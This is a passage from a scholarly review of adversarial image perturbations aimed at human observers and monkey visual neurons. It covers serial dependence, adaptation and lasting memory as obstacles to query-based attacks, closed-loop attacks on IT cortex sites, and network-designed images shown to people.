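| Equal in all directions | 4% | 59% |
| Shaped like the effects of attacks | 33% | 75% |

Noise of equal strength in all directions protected very well against the attacker without gradients, who better approximates someone attacking a person, but hardly at all against the attacker with gradients. The shaped noise protected much better against the attacker with gradients, though adversarial training still did better in a direct comparison with a smaller budget (74% versus 57%).

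The benefit of noise also depends on the processing it is combined with. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), randomness made networks with a front end modelled on the retina more robust, but it did not improve two defences that compress or simplify the image first.

Whether noise protects people in the same way depends on where it arises. Preble and colleagues found that noise helped most in a network's early layers, but they note that sensory neurons near the eye respond much more consistently than neurons in the cortex. If the early layers correspond to the eye, most human noise arises too late to provide this kind of protection. They suggest comparing the whole network with the cortex instead, which would mean the noise arises early enough to help. Double-pass ratios cannot show where the noise arises, because they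 combine noise from every stage. Psychophysical models usually place the noise late, where it could only conceal a weakness, while some recordings of brain activity suggest that it arises much earlier.

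## Observers who change: serial dependence, adaptation, learning and memory

Viewing a picture changes the observer. Some visual neurons respond less for a while, the last few pictures influence the judgement of the next one, and the person may remember what the picture showed. This is a problem for the double-pass method, in which the second showing of a picture is treated as a repeat of the first. Experimenters cannot erase these effects, and although some fade with time, others can last for life.

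Carryover of this kind shifts the answers in a direction that depends on what the observer saw before, so it does not simply average out as internal noise does. If an attacker always shows the pictures in the same order, collecting more answers makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

### Effects that last seconds or minutes

Serial dependence, the pull of recent stimuli on the current judgement, fades fastest. Jason Fischer and David Whitney measured it in 2014 by showing people a series of striped patches at different tilts and asking them to reproduce each one. People's errors leaned towards the tilt of the previous patch, most strongly when the two tilts were fairly similar (Cicchini, Mikellidou and Burr, *Serial Dependence in Perception*, 2024). Manassi, Murai and Whitney combined the later measurements in *Serial dependence in visual perception* (2023). Of 22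 studies that gave the pull in degrees, 19 found a positive one, and the median was 2.2°. Across all kinds of stimuli, the pull faded with a time constant of about 12 to 20 seconds, or three to five trials.

Serial dependence can be large for faces. In *Illusion of visual stability through active perceptual serial dependence* (Manassi and Whitney, 2022), people watched a 30-second film of a face that gradually grew older, then rated the age of the final face. Their average answer was 20.2 years, compared with 25.5 among people who saw the same face without the film. The film therefore shifted the average answer by about five years with no perturbation of the picture being judged. In a further experiment, the film still influenced ratings after a gap of 15 seconds.

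Sensory adaptation has the opposite effect. After someone looks at one stimulus for a long time, a neutral stimulus tends to look like the opposite of the first, so a vertical line seems to lean left after a line that leaned right. Burton, Jeffery and colleagues (2016) studied this with facial expressions in *The Timecourse of Expression Aftereffects*. The aftereffect grew with the logarithm of the viewing time, so each doubling added about the same amount. It decayed exponentially and was still present after 32 seconds of blank screen.

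Time alone does not always remove an aftereffect. After people watch a moving pattern for a minute, a still one seems to drift for tens of seconds. But if they sit in darkness before looking at the still pattern, they may see the drift minutes or even hours later, which suggests that seeing other things does more to end the effect than waiting does.

According to *Reactivation of previous decisions repulsively biases sensory encoding but attractively biases decision-making*, earlier decisions push the sensory response away from what the person decided before and pull the new decision towards it. Because both effects can act on the same trial, an attacker cannot subtract one fixed correction. In *Serial dependence revealed in history-dependent perceptual templates*, Murai and Whitney (2021) write that the pull is generally stronger when the earlier picture was clear and the current one is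 faint, and the push is generally stronger when the earlier picture was faint and the current one is clear. *Retention interval modulates motion-history biases in visual motion perception* describes a continuing disagreement among researchers about whether the pull arises in perception, in memory or in several places at once.

### Effects that last days or months

Some aftereffects depend on a combination of features, and these can last much longer. In the best known, the McCollough effect, a person looks at stripes of one colour running one way and stripes of another colour running the other way. Colourless stripes then look tinted, and the tint depends on which way they run, as *The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship* explains.

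*Extremely long-term persistence of the McCollough effect* (1975) compares two ways of measuring how long the tint lasts. One group of 16 people took a test immediately and again after 8, 24, 56 and 120 hours, and their effect had gone by the last test. Five other groups of 16 each took their first test at just one of those times, and showed little decline even at 120 hours. Further groups waited up to 2,040 hours (85 days), and their effect was still at more than half strength. Repeated testing, not time, had removed most of the effect in the first group. An attacker who checks an observer's state between trials may also change it.

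Contingent aftereffects occur with faces as well as coloured stripes. *A category contingent aftereffect for faces labelled with different religious affiliation* reports one that was still present seven days after people adapted to the faces.

Observers also improve with practice, which psychologists call perceptual learning. *Serial dependence predicts generalization in perceptual learning* uses data from 50 people and more than 200,000 trials. On each trial, three diagonal lines appeared for 10 milliseconds among horizontal ones, a masking pattern followed, and the observer reported whether the three lines formed a vertical or a horizontal group. People needed a delay of about 126 milliseconds before the mask at first, but only 80 by the eighth day. This practice could help an attacker, because a more sensitive observer gives more reliable answers, but measurements from the first day no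 longer describe the observer a week later.

Some learned adjustments also last for weeks. In *Visual mode switching learned through repeated adaptation to color*, people wore red glasses over five days and became quicker at adjusting to them. About a month later, 66% of the change remained.

### Pictures that people cannot unsee

The clearest case of an irreversible change involves Mooney images, which are photographs with every pixel turned either black or white. This removes the texture and leaves edges that are hard to interpret because, as *MooneyMaker* explains, an edge may belong to an object or only to a shadow. In a well-known example, a dalmatian is hidden among black and white patches. Most viewers see only the patches at first, but once they have found the dog, Cicchini and colleagues write, they see it immediately every time, even years later.

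In *Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception*, 19 people saw 33 Mooney images six times each, then the grey photograph each was made from, then the Mooney images six more times. Each time, they pressed a button to report whether they could recognize and name the object. *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior* reports that repetition alone seldom helps people recognize such images, but that after one look at the original they recognize them without effort for days, months or even a lifetime. Washington Square News (2026) reported that people in a recent experiment at NYU Langone became twice as good at recognizing the images after seeing the originals.

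The Mooney image is unchanged, but the experimenter can never measure that person's first response to it again. Some of these insights probably fade. In *Uncovering camouflage*, Ludmer, Dudai and Rubin (2011) found that activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion and memory, predicted people's memory for the solutions a week later. But an attacker cannot make a particular person forget a particular picture.

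### What carryover does to a search

A search like HopSkipJump shows one almost identical image after another, and serial dependence is strong under just these conditions. Cicchini and colleagues give a formula for an observer who makes the best use of the recent past. The response y is a weighted average of the current stimulus and the previous one:

y = (1 − w) · x_now + w · x_before, with w = σ²_now / (σ²_now + σ²_before + d²).

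The two σ² terms are the variances of the observer's impressions, and d is the difference between the stimuli. If both impressions are equally noisy, the previous stimulus gets a weight of 1/2 when the two are identical, 1/3 when they differ by one standard deviation and 1/11 when they differ by three. The probes in a search usually differ by less than the observer's noise, so each answer would reflect roughly the average of the last two images.

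Each new change would then have only half its normal effect on the answer. If the noise arises after the averaging, the attacker needs four times as many answers, by the earlier formula for repeated questions. If it arises before the averaging, the attacker needs only twice as many, because averaging also reduces the noise.

A well-informed attacker can avoid much of this loss. If every answer reflects two images, the attacker can attribute it to both random probes instead of only the second. To do this, the attacker must know how strong the pull is in a given person, but in the texture experiment its strength was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.51 between the first four days and the last four.

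The same averaging may give people some protection outside the laboratory. Someone who sees one altered glimpse in a run of unaltered ones would partly average it away. That would not help against an altered printed picture, which stays the same for as long as the person looks at it.

Bias from earlier pictures is harder to correct in the part of a search that moves steadily in one direction. Suppose an attacker starts from a picture that the observer calls a dog and moves it step by step towards a photograph of a cat. The earlier, more dog-like pictures could keep the observer answering "dog" after a new observer would have stopped. The attacker would then underestimate how much the cat photograph must be perturbed to get the answer "dog".

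Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, show how large such a lag can be. Their participants watched a cartoon couch slowly change colour for up to 40 seconds, then picked its colour from a wheel. After the longest films, their answers best matched the colour from about 13 seconds earlier in one experiment and 27 seconds earlier in another. In the second experiment, 78% of participants noticed no change. A search that shows separate images would probably produce a weaker lag, because Manassi and Whitney found a smaller effect when their film advanced in a few large steps. Adaptation could also push the answers the other way. An attacker can check for both effects by showing the final image to someone who hasn't seen the rest of the search.

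**Stale gradients.** Murai and Whitney asked 22 people to look for faint vertical stripes in noise, and occasionally showed them a clear, tilted striped patch. The classification image from all the trials was centred on 92.5°, close to vertical. When they sorted the trials by the tilt of the last clear patch, and mirrored one set so that both leaned the same way, the classification image was centred on 78.8°. The shift was as large four to seven trials after the tilted patch as in the first three.

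The overall image looked vertical because the tilts to either side cancelled, but it did not describe what people were looking for on most trials. If an attacker's search drifts in one direction, its images would not balance out in this way, so a gradient estimated early in the search may point the wrong way later. Murai and Whitney suggest that experimenters could get clearer classification images by accounting for the recent past, and attackers could do the same.

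An observer who has seen the original photograph of a cat may go on answering "cat" to altered versions that would have fooled a newcomer. One who first saw a clear dog may answer "dog" to versions that a newcomer would still call a cat. Images near a category boundary are ambiguous, like Mooney images, so earlier knowledge can easily decide the answer. This fits the texture experiment, where the combined pull of earlier trials was 40% when the current target was barely visible and earlier ones had been clear, but only 5% when the current target was easy to see. Carryover should therefore distort the search more than a final test on a nearly clear photograph.

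People also learn what the experiment is about. Frey and Whitney gave each online participant a single trial, because anyone who knew the couch could change might have watched it differently. When they tested 12 people repeatedly in the laboratory, the average error was 3 degrees of hue, compared with 14 online. The two experiments used different colour scales, so the errors are only roughly comparable, but people who knew about the change still showed the bias.

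### Shuffling, waiting and fresh observers

Random order turns most short-lived carryover into something like noise, because each image follows every other equally often. This works well when the experimenter has made all the images in advance. In a search, the images in each round depend on earlier answers, so the attacker can shuffle them only within a round.

An attacker could instead run searches on 20 different photographs and rotate among them. At the roughly six seconds per trial that Reznik and colleagues' participants took, each photograph would return every two minutes, long after most of the pull had faded. Changing the subject from one trial to the next should also help. When Frey and Whitney replaced the couch with a boat of the same planned colour at the moment of the question, the average error fell from 18 degrees to 6. But some studies in the meta-analysis by Manassi and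 colleagues found a push away from stimuli seen minutes earlier. Rotation would not remove that push or stop people from recognizing a photograph.

Longer gaps between answers make them more independent. In *Facilitating Stable Representations* (Corbett, Fischer and Whitney, 2011), people estimated the number of dots in displays that returned after one to four trials or more. Combining estimates of the same display gave more information when they were made further apart. If the pull of earlier trials fades exponentially, waiting three time constants leaves 5% of it. That takes 36 to 60 seconds per trial, so 1,000 answers would take 10 to 17 hours instead of less than two. The gain is still uncertain, because doubling the time between trials in the texture experiment weakened the influence of older trials but did not change that of the most recent ones.

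The most thorough remedy is to use a new person for every trial, as Manassi and Whitney did, which removes all carryover from earlier trials, including memory. It also suits part of HopSkipJump, because the probes in one round do not depend on each other's answers and 100 people could judge them at the same time. The drawback is that each answer comes from a different visual system.

In a simple model, each person has a most sensitive direction, and the cosine between any two people's directions is r. Each direction then consists of a shared part of length √r and an individual part. An attacker who averages answers over many people cancels the individual parts and finds the shared direction, whose cosine with any one person's direction is √r. The shared part also has a weaker effect on each answer, so the attacker needs 1/r times as many answers to estimate it as accurately as one person's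 own direction.

| Cosine between two people's directions | Best cosine with one person's direction | Perturbation needed, compared with one made for that person | Answers needed, compared with a search on one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.1 times as large | 1.25 times as many |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 5 times | 25 times |

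With r = 0.25, error-free answers and a search in 100 dimensions, the attacker would need about 210 people to reach a cosine of 0.5 with the shared direction, about as many as Frey and Whitney recruited for each of their online experiments. If answers are right only 55% of the time, the number rises to about 21,000. People also place the boundary between two categories at different points, so an image that is ambiguous for one person may be obvious to another. This variation increases the number of answers needed in much the same way as internal noise does.

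Nobody seems to have measured r for the small perturbations that matter here, but the digit experiments of Wei and colleagues offer a hint. Training their networks on pooled answers improved predictions about four times as much as further training on each person's own answers, so most of what the networks could learn was common to the group, at least for ambiguous digits. If the same holds for photographs, an attacker would lose fairly little by pooling answers.

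An observer can't be reset between trials, but an attacker who wants an image that misleads people in general can get around most of this problem by using fresh observers, as long as enough are available. If the search averages responses over 200 people, a weakness peculiar to one of them contributes only a two-hundredth of the average, and the search would almost certainly miss it. A failed search on a pool of people is therefore evidence that they share no weakness that the search could have found, but each of them may still have weaknesses of their own.

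To find the directions of image change that mislead a person, the attacker has to question that person many times, but the person can give a first response to each photograph only once. The attacker can ask about many photographs, once each, and combine the answers into a single direction. But if the misleading direction differs from one photograph to the next, the attacker has to find each one from a single answer, because any later answer may be affected by having seen the photograph before.

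## Closed-loop attacks on visual neurons in monkeys

An electrode in a monkey's visual cortex gives an attacker a numerical score for every picture, rather than the hard label that a button press gives. In most of these experiments the monkey sees about five pictures a second, roughly thirty times the pace of Reznik and colleagues' participants, and every recording site returns its own score. Neurons are noisy and adapt, as people do, but with this much data researchers can fit a model to particular neurons, attack the model, show the resulting pictures to the monkey and use its neurons' responses to improve the model.

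### From evolved pictures to fitted models

The first searches of this kind used no model of the neuron. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network Reveals Coding* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used a generative network to turn lists of numbers into pictures, and a genetic algorithm to make new lists from the ones whose pictures made a neuron fire most. The evolved pictures made neurons fire more than large sets of natural images did. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) tested the method on units of artificial networks, where it could run far more searches than in an animal. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual* (2026) uses a version that shows each picture only once and runs two searches at the same time, with their pictures mixed together, so that a change in the monkey's state affects both.

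These searches build a picture from scratch and have no perturbation budget. They show that a noisy, adapting neuron can guide an optimizer, but they don't show how small a change to a given photograph would be enough.

In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo instead fitted an encoding model, which predicts neural activity from a picture, and used its gradients to generate images. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) reports that these images either activated a chosen neuron more strongly than hundreds of naturalistic images did or excited one neuron while keeping the activity of its recorded neighbours low.

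Yuan and colleagues added a limit on how much each image could change and a target category. They fitted a standard ResNet-101 to 22 face-selective neurons in one monkey, using about 1,000 pictures of objects, and the model explained around 40% of the variation in responses to new images. They then altered photographs of human faces so that the model's simulated neurons would respond as they do to monkey faces. At the largest change allowed, about 0.11 per pixel value, a classifier using recorded neural responses from two monkeys classified 19% of the altered faces as monkey faces. Blending each human face towards the nearest monkey face in the collection reached 10%, or 16% if the researchers first aligned the two pictures. The best method, at 21%, used a network that translates one type of picture into another and used no neural data.

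The fitted model gave only a modest advantage, and the changes were easy to see. Ordinary adversarial images, made using 14 networks, had essentially no effect on the neurons.

### Six days of attack and refitting

Guo and colleagues worked with much smaller changes, of the size that researchers use against networks. They define the sensitivity of a recording site, for a photograph x and an L2 budget ε, as the largest change in its response r that any allowed perturbation can cause:

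s(x, ε) = max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

They average this over many photographs and divide by σ, the standard deviation of the site's responses to clean images. Dividing by σ lets them compare a neuron, whose response is measured in spikes per second, with a network unit, whose output has no units. For example, if σ is 40 spikes per second and an attack shifts the site's response by 20 on average, the normalized sensitivity is 0.5.

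Finding the maximum would require white-box access, so Guo and colleagues approached it with a daily loop. Their monkey had two electrode grids in IT cortex, and they used 21 sites, each picking up signals from several neurons.

1. The model starts as a robustly trained ResNet-50 with 21 added outputs, one per site, connected at random.
2. For each site and photograph, the researchers run a gradient attack on the model twice, once to raise the site's response and once to lower it, and keep the version with the larger predicted effect.
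3. The monkey looks at the clean and altered pictures in shuffled order, for 100 milliseconds each, in a session of about five hours. The response is the number of spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appears.
4. The researchers retrain the whole model on the responses to both kinds of picture and start again the next day with new photographs.

This is adversarial training that uses the responses of the monkey's neurons as the correct answers. The loop ran for six days, and the main results come from the sixth day.

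By then the IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in the last layer before the output of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two robustly trained networks. Every site was vulnerable. In a closer test of three sites with 100 photographs, small changes to most of the photographs were effective.

The researchers could also overturn a site's preferences by taking photographs from the category it responded to least and altering them to raise its response. The table converts the L2 sizes to root-mean-square changes per pixel value, for a 224 × 224 colour image.

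| L2 size | Change per value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0026 | Measurable shifts in the sites' responses; people cannot reliably see the change |
| 4 | 0.010 | The average site responds to its least preferred category as strongly as to its favourite |
| 10 | 0.026 | The same pictures draw 310 spikes per second on average, against 216 for the favourite category |
| 21–43 | 0.055–0.11 | The range that Yuan and colleagues tested on faces |

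The altered pictures that excited a site most did not usually look like its preferred category. For example, a site that prefers faces can respond strongly to an altered picture of a dog that still looks like a dog.

In a separate test of visibility, fifty people saw two pictures in quick succession, each for a tenth of a second, and reported whether the pictures were identical. For perturbations of size 1, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored 97.4% on trials that paired two different photographs, which shows they were paying attention.

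### Why the sensitivity is a lower bound

Sensitivity is defined by the worst perturbation of a given size, and an attack on an imperfect model of an IT site finds a less damaging one. For the network units, Guo and colleagues had exact gradients and kept the best of 100 attacks from different starting points. The comparison therefore favors the IT sites, and stronger attacks on them could only raise their measured sensitivity. This strengthens the finding that IT sites are no more robust than units in robustly trained networks, but it also means that their advantage over the standard network is at most tenfold.

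The way Guo and colleagues averaged the responses also kept the figure low. They counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's model had predicted and as negative if it went the other way, so random variation cancels out and each wrong prediction lowers the estimate. Averaging absolute differences would have suggested an effect even if the perturbation did nothing. For example, if a site's response to an unchanged picture varies with a standard deviation of 10 spikes per second, two recordings differ by about 11 on average.

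The effect at ε = 1 grew 2.7-fold as the researchers' data for fitting the model increased from 20,000 samples on the second day to 100,000 on the sixth. The access explanation predicts this growth, because the perturbation budget stayed the same and only the attacker's information improved.

Query theory's square-root rule for poor estimates roughly predicts that five times the data should multiply the effect by about 2.2. The effect grew by a factor of 2.7, which suggests that the early attacks were far from the best possible, but two measurements aren't enough to tell how close the last attacks came to the best possible. If the effect kept growing at the same rate relative to the data, the sites would match the standard network after about 40 times as much data, or some 200 more days of recording. The growth may not continue at that rate, and implants may not last that long. The representation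 explanation could still account for any part of the tenfold gap that more data wouldn't close.

Yuan and colleagues raise the same difficulty about their own comparison. Changing people's answers about faces took a mean squared change over 100 times as large as the change that fooled networks. They call this ratio a likely overestimate because they could optimize images for networks much more readily. Squaring the changes also makes the gap look larger. Measured as the change per pixel value, it is 11-fold to 19-fold, not far from the tenfold gap in IT.

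### Steering several sites at once

A person's decision presumably depends on many neurons, so an attacker needs to know whether a picture can push the activity of a whole group in a chosen direction. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues tested this in three monkeys. On the first day they recorded the responses of about ten IT sites to at least 10,000 natural images, each shown twice. Overnight they fitted a robustly trained ResNet-50 to these sites and used it to alter a new set of photographs. On the second day they showed the clean and altered versions in random order, typically 40 times each.

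Let Δ be the vector of changes in the sites' responses, each measured in units of that site's normal variation (σ), and let u be a unit vector in the target direction. The intended shift is Δ·u, and everything else in Δ is a side effect. The attack maximizes the shift predicted by the model while keeping the predicted side effects below a limit of 0.1σ to 0.5σ. It does not limit how much the pixels change. The researchers describe the altered pictures as nearly imperceptible, but they did not test this on observers.

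When the target was a single site in a group of seven, the three sites tested shifted by 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ. The first site fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second for clean photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones. For targets that combined several sites, the typical shift was 2.7σ, which is large because 4σ covers about 95% of a site's normal range.

The intended shift was about 2.6 times as large as the average side effect in each other direction. A group of ten sites has nine such directions, and their side effects combine to roughly 3σ, so the cosine between the actual change and the intended one was only about 0.65. Because the side effects differed from picture to picture and the intended shift did not, averaging over all the photographs raises the ratio to 4.9 and the cosine to about 0.85. A later brain area that combines information over a second or two would thus receive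 the attacker's signal with smaller side effects, relative to the intended shift, than any single picture produces.

To imitate natural viewing, Gaziv and colleagues took twelve snapshots with a smartphone and cut eight patches from each. The monkeys saw each patch for 180 milliseconds in a fixed order, as if their eyes were moving around the scene. Typical shifts were 2.9σ, compared with 3.2σ under the usual laboratory conditions. But the monkeys kept their eyes on a dot, and the researchers knew every patch beforehand. To attack a freely moving observer, an attacker would have to compute a new perturbation for each glance before the glance ended.

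That computation seems unavoidable. When the researchers used their model to search for one fixed perturbation that would push the sites the same way on every photograph, the predicted effect fell to zero. They did not test this on the monkeys. If the model is right, an attacker cannot get around people's memory for pictures by asking about each of many photographs once and combining the answers.

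The model ranked the target directions fairly well by how easily a picture could produce them, but it overestimated both the size of the shifts and their precision. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that each monkey may have peculiarities that no single network captures, that the network may model the visual system incorrectly, or that the links between its units and the recorded sites may be inaccurate. They explored the last possibility in a simulation that used units of their own network in place of the monkey's recorded sites. Even when they fitted the links with as many images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended shift to side effects was five times lower than predicted. Imperfect fitting alone can therefore greatly weaken an attack, even when the surrogate has the same structure as the target.

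### Why good predictions can make poor attacks

Researchers usually judge an encoding model by how well it predicts responses to natural images. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang et al., 2025) compared a standard and a robustly trained ResNet-50 that predicted these responses about equally well. The experimenters used each network to alter ten photographs in eleven steps, intended to move a site's response from low to high. At the five most reliable sites in one monkey, the average correlation between intended and actual responses was 0.86 for images made with the robust network and 0.47 for those made with the standard one. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.71 and 0.31.

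Wang (2025, *SfN Nanosymposium*) reports the same advantage for robustly trained networks across ten networks and recordings from five macaques. Reznik and colleagues cite Prince and colleagues (2026) for the finding that robust models control neurons more strongly.

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how a model can predict neural responses well but control them poorly. A linear encoding model predicts a response by multiplying each feature of a picture by a weight and adding the results. Natural images vary little in some features, such as very fine detail, so a badly wrong weight on one of these features barely affects the predictions. An attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the full error in that weight carries over into the altered picture.

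Suppose a site responds only to feature a, with a true weight of 1, and a fitted model gets that weight right but gives a second feature, b, a weight of 10 instead of 0. Across natural images, a has a standard deviation of 1 and b has a standard deviation of 0.01. The model's prediction errors then have a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the model still explains 99% of the variation in the site's responses. But an attack along the model's weights changes b ten times as much as a. Because the site does not respond to b, the attack has only about a tenth of the effect that an attack of the same size on a alone would have.

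An attacker's model may therefore predict neurons almost perfectly but estimate their gradients very poorly, in which case a weak effect is poor evidence that the neurons are robust. More data and less noise reduce the errors in the model's weights, which fits the growth that Guo and colleagues saw. Training their model on responses to altered pictures as well as natural ones probably helped. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) found that a model of area V4, an earlier stage than IT, predicted 85% of sites well on naturalistic images but only 38% on synthesized patterns.

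### Sensitive neurons, stable recognition

Guo and colleagues call their result an apparent paradox. IT cortex supplies much of the information that primates use to recognize objects, yet its sites are at least as fragile as units in robustly trained networks. The networks of this kind that Reznik and colleagues list lose up to two-fifths of their correct answers under attack at a budget of 0.016. If the brain derived categories from IT as these networks derive them from their last layer, people should misname many pictures attacked at that budget, but they do not seem to. Guo and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Recognition may not be robust after all, or the wider population in IT, or some later area, may correct the errors.

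The access explanation supports the first answer. Nobody had attacked human recognition with a closed loop like the one used on the monkeys' neurons, and Guo and colleagues propose doing so. The following year, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo changed what observers reported by using robustly trained surrogate models, even without a loop. For larger perturbations, there is also evidence that perception changes along with neural responses. Yuan and colleagues showed people the altered faces they had shown the monkeys. The pictures that shifted the monkeys' neurons furthest towards the wrong category also tended to mislead people, and the match was as close as differences between individuals allowed.

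The paradox at ε = 1 is weaker than it looks. Guo and colleagues made their perturbations for 21 neural sites in one monkey and then showed them to people, whose neurons may be sensitive to other changes. Noticing a difference between two flashed pictures is also a different task from naming an object. The monkeys in the experiments by Guo, Gaziv and Yuan only had to look at a dot, so nobody knows how they would have classified the altered pictures.

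Whether the population could correct errors depends on how the sites' weaknesses are related. Suppose a decision in a later area depends on the sum of N sites' responses, which vary independently across natural images. An attack that moves one site by 2.7σ moves the sum by only 2.7/√N of its own standard deviation, or 0.09 for 1,000 sites. Pooling reduces the effect this much because the attack targets a single site. If the most damaging perturbations for different sites point in unrelated directions, an attacker who targets the sum can combine them, and the sum is exactly as sensitive as a single site, relative to its normal range.

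Pooling gives protection if the sites' responses rise and fall together when the object changes from a dog to a cat, but the sites have unrelated weaknesses. The difference between the categories then grows with the number of sites, N, while the effect of the best attack grows only with √N, so 100 such sites would be ten times as robust as one. If the sites also share their weaknesses, the advantage disappears. Gaziv and colleagues found that their model could not change one site's response without some effect on the others, so the weaknesses are partly shared. Ten sites are far too few to show how widely weaknesses are shared in an area with about 10 million neurons.

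Later areas could also be unaffected by some of the activity in IT. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many patterns of IT activity may go with the same percept, so a large shift need not change what the animal sees. In a possible example from the face experiment, Yuan and colleagues turned some of their perturbations upside down before adding them to human faces. The classifier reading the monkeys' neurons classified 16% of one set of these images as monkey faces, nearly as many as with the upright version. People were not fooled in the same way. The classifier, which had only a small sample of neurons, may have relied on activity that the brain gives little weight.

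Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared only the activity that separates one category from another. Image by image, this activity in V4 and IT had a correlation of 0.57 between two monkeys. The correlation between monkeys and standard networks averaged 0.29, and it was no higher for robustly trained networks. A surrogate can therefore be good at changing activity at single sites but still be a poor model of the signals that separate categories. If an attack built on that surrogate changes neurons' activity but not recognition, the reason may be the surrogate's poor match to those signals rather than any correction in the brain.

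Experiments that stimulate IT directly test whether a change there is enough to alter a choice. In *Model-guided microstimulation steers primate visual behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) passed small currents through electrodes in IT while two monkeys matched a picture to one of two alternatives. They used a model to choose the electrodes and pictures. In the first experiment, the monkeys' choices changed more when the model predicted larger effects (correlations of 0.58 and 0.53), but the average change was not reliably different from zero. In the second, with one monkey, choices shifted in the intended direction (p = 0.043), but the predictions no longer matched the size of the shifts. Failing signals from the implants prevented further tests, including a comparison with randomly chosen electrodes.

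Mehrer and colleagues also describe an epilepsy patient who, when doctors electrically stimulated a face-selective region of his brain, saw faces on top of whatever he was looking at. This is stronger evidence that activity at this level can reach perception uncorrected. But a current excites many neighbouring neurons at once, and an image perturbation aimed at a few sites may not, so later areas might suppress the perturbation's effects but not the current's.

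The first answer is currently better supported at larger perturbation sizes, where choices and neural responses change together, but neither answer has much support at the smallest sizes. A direct test would train a monkey to report categories, record from its IT cortex while it does, and aim the perturbations at the category signal across all the recorded sites. If that signal switched to the wrong category and the monkey still answered correctly, something outside those sites would be correcting the error. If the monkey's answers changed too, its recognition would not be robust. A failure to change the signal at all would be the hardest result to interpret, because a model built with another day of recordings might succeed.

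## Images designed on networks and shown to people

Very few people have electrodes in their visual cortex, so researchers who want to fool human observers usually design images on surrogate networks and rely on the effect transferring to people. Three experiments between 2018 and 2023 did this with ordinary photographs, with results ranging from a bias of two percentage points to an almost complete failure to name the original object. Larger perturbations account for some of that range, but the choice of surrogate matters at least as much. At the same perturbation size, one network's images left people's answers almost unchanged, while another's changed most of them.

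### Brief glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues wanted a task hard enough to reveal a small effect. They flashed each image for 63 to 71 milliseconds and followed it with ten high-contrast patterns, which cut short the brain's processing of the image. Their 38 participants then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

To make the images, the researchers attacked ten networks at once, since a perturbation that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They placed a layer in front of each network that blurs the outer parts of the image, as the eye does, so the search could not rely on detail people would not see. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 of 255 levels, which is easy to notice on a screen. As a control, people saw photographs with the perturbation turned upside down, which keeps its strength and texture but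 no longer lines it up with the object. The flipped perturbation changed the answers of two further networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright version fooled them on 57% to 89%.

People made more mistakes with the upright version than with the control. Veerabadran and colleagues, who later published the same data alongside new experiments, put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another condition, neither answer on offer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane, perturbed so that networks called it a dog, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the targeted category more often than chance, mainly when they answered quickly. The perturbation therefore pushed them towards a particular answer, which simply degrading the picture would not do.

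Wichmann and Geirhos object that these conditions are far from ordinary object recognition. People classified even unaltered photographs correctly only about 75% of the time, and the two categories in each pair resemble each other. The images also covered about 14 degrees of the visual field, while sharp central vision covers roughly 2. Wichmann and Geirhos consider these sensible choices for detecting a small effect, but the results don't show whether anyone would misname a photograph they could see clearly.

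People identified most of the images correctly when they had no time limit. In the cat and dog task, 50 other participants still made mistakes on 13.5% of the images with the upright perturbation, compared with 8.9% for the control. Veerabadran and colleagues suspect that perturbations this large partly hide the details that distinguish the two animals.

Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why people are harder to fool when they have more time. The visual cortex has many feedback and sideways connections, which need time to act and may make human vision more robust. Alternatively, people with plenty of time may be just as vulnerable, but to images that an attacker cannot find using networks that process a picture in a single pass. These are small-scale versions of the representation and access explanations, respectively, and the 2018 experiment could not distinguish between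 them.

### Unlimited time and smaller changes

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit, lowered the budget to between 2 and 16 levels, and asked participants which of two versions of a photograph looked more like, for example, a cat. Both versions show the same object, so participants cannot choose by identifying it, and a very faint influence may affect their choice. The average biases they found, 4 to 6 points, combine results from all four budgets.

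Choosing a control image was difficult. If the attack makes one version of a cat photograph more cat-like and the other less so, it may simply sharpen one and blur the other. If the second version has the same perturbation mirrored, people may notice that one looks more distorted and choose on that basis. In their last version of the task, the researchers therefore altered both images, one towards cat and the other towards truck, and asked in some blocks which was more cat-like and in others which was more truck-like. Anyone who always preferred the cleaner image would score 50%. People scored above that, even though some of the pictures showed something unrelated to either question, such as an omelette.

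With changes of at most 2 levels, people chose the predicted image on 52% of trials in this task, while a network not used in the search chose it on 85.3%. An attacker would need about 1,700 human answers to identify the preferred image in such a pair with 95% confidence.

These two percentages probably exaggerate the difference in sensitivity. A standard network has no internal noise, so it picks the predicted image whenever the perturbation moves its scores the right way, however slightly. Suppose that the perturbations also moved people's impressions in the predicted direction on 85.3% of pairs. Noise in people's judgement would still lower their score to 52% if the two impressions differed by about 7% of that noise. But people and networks did not agree closely about which images worked best. Across the three versions of the task, people's bias on each image had a correlation of 0.13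 to 0.29 with the bias of a network that was not used in the search.

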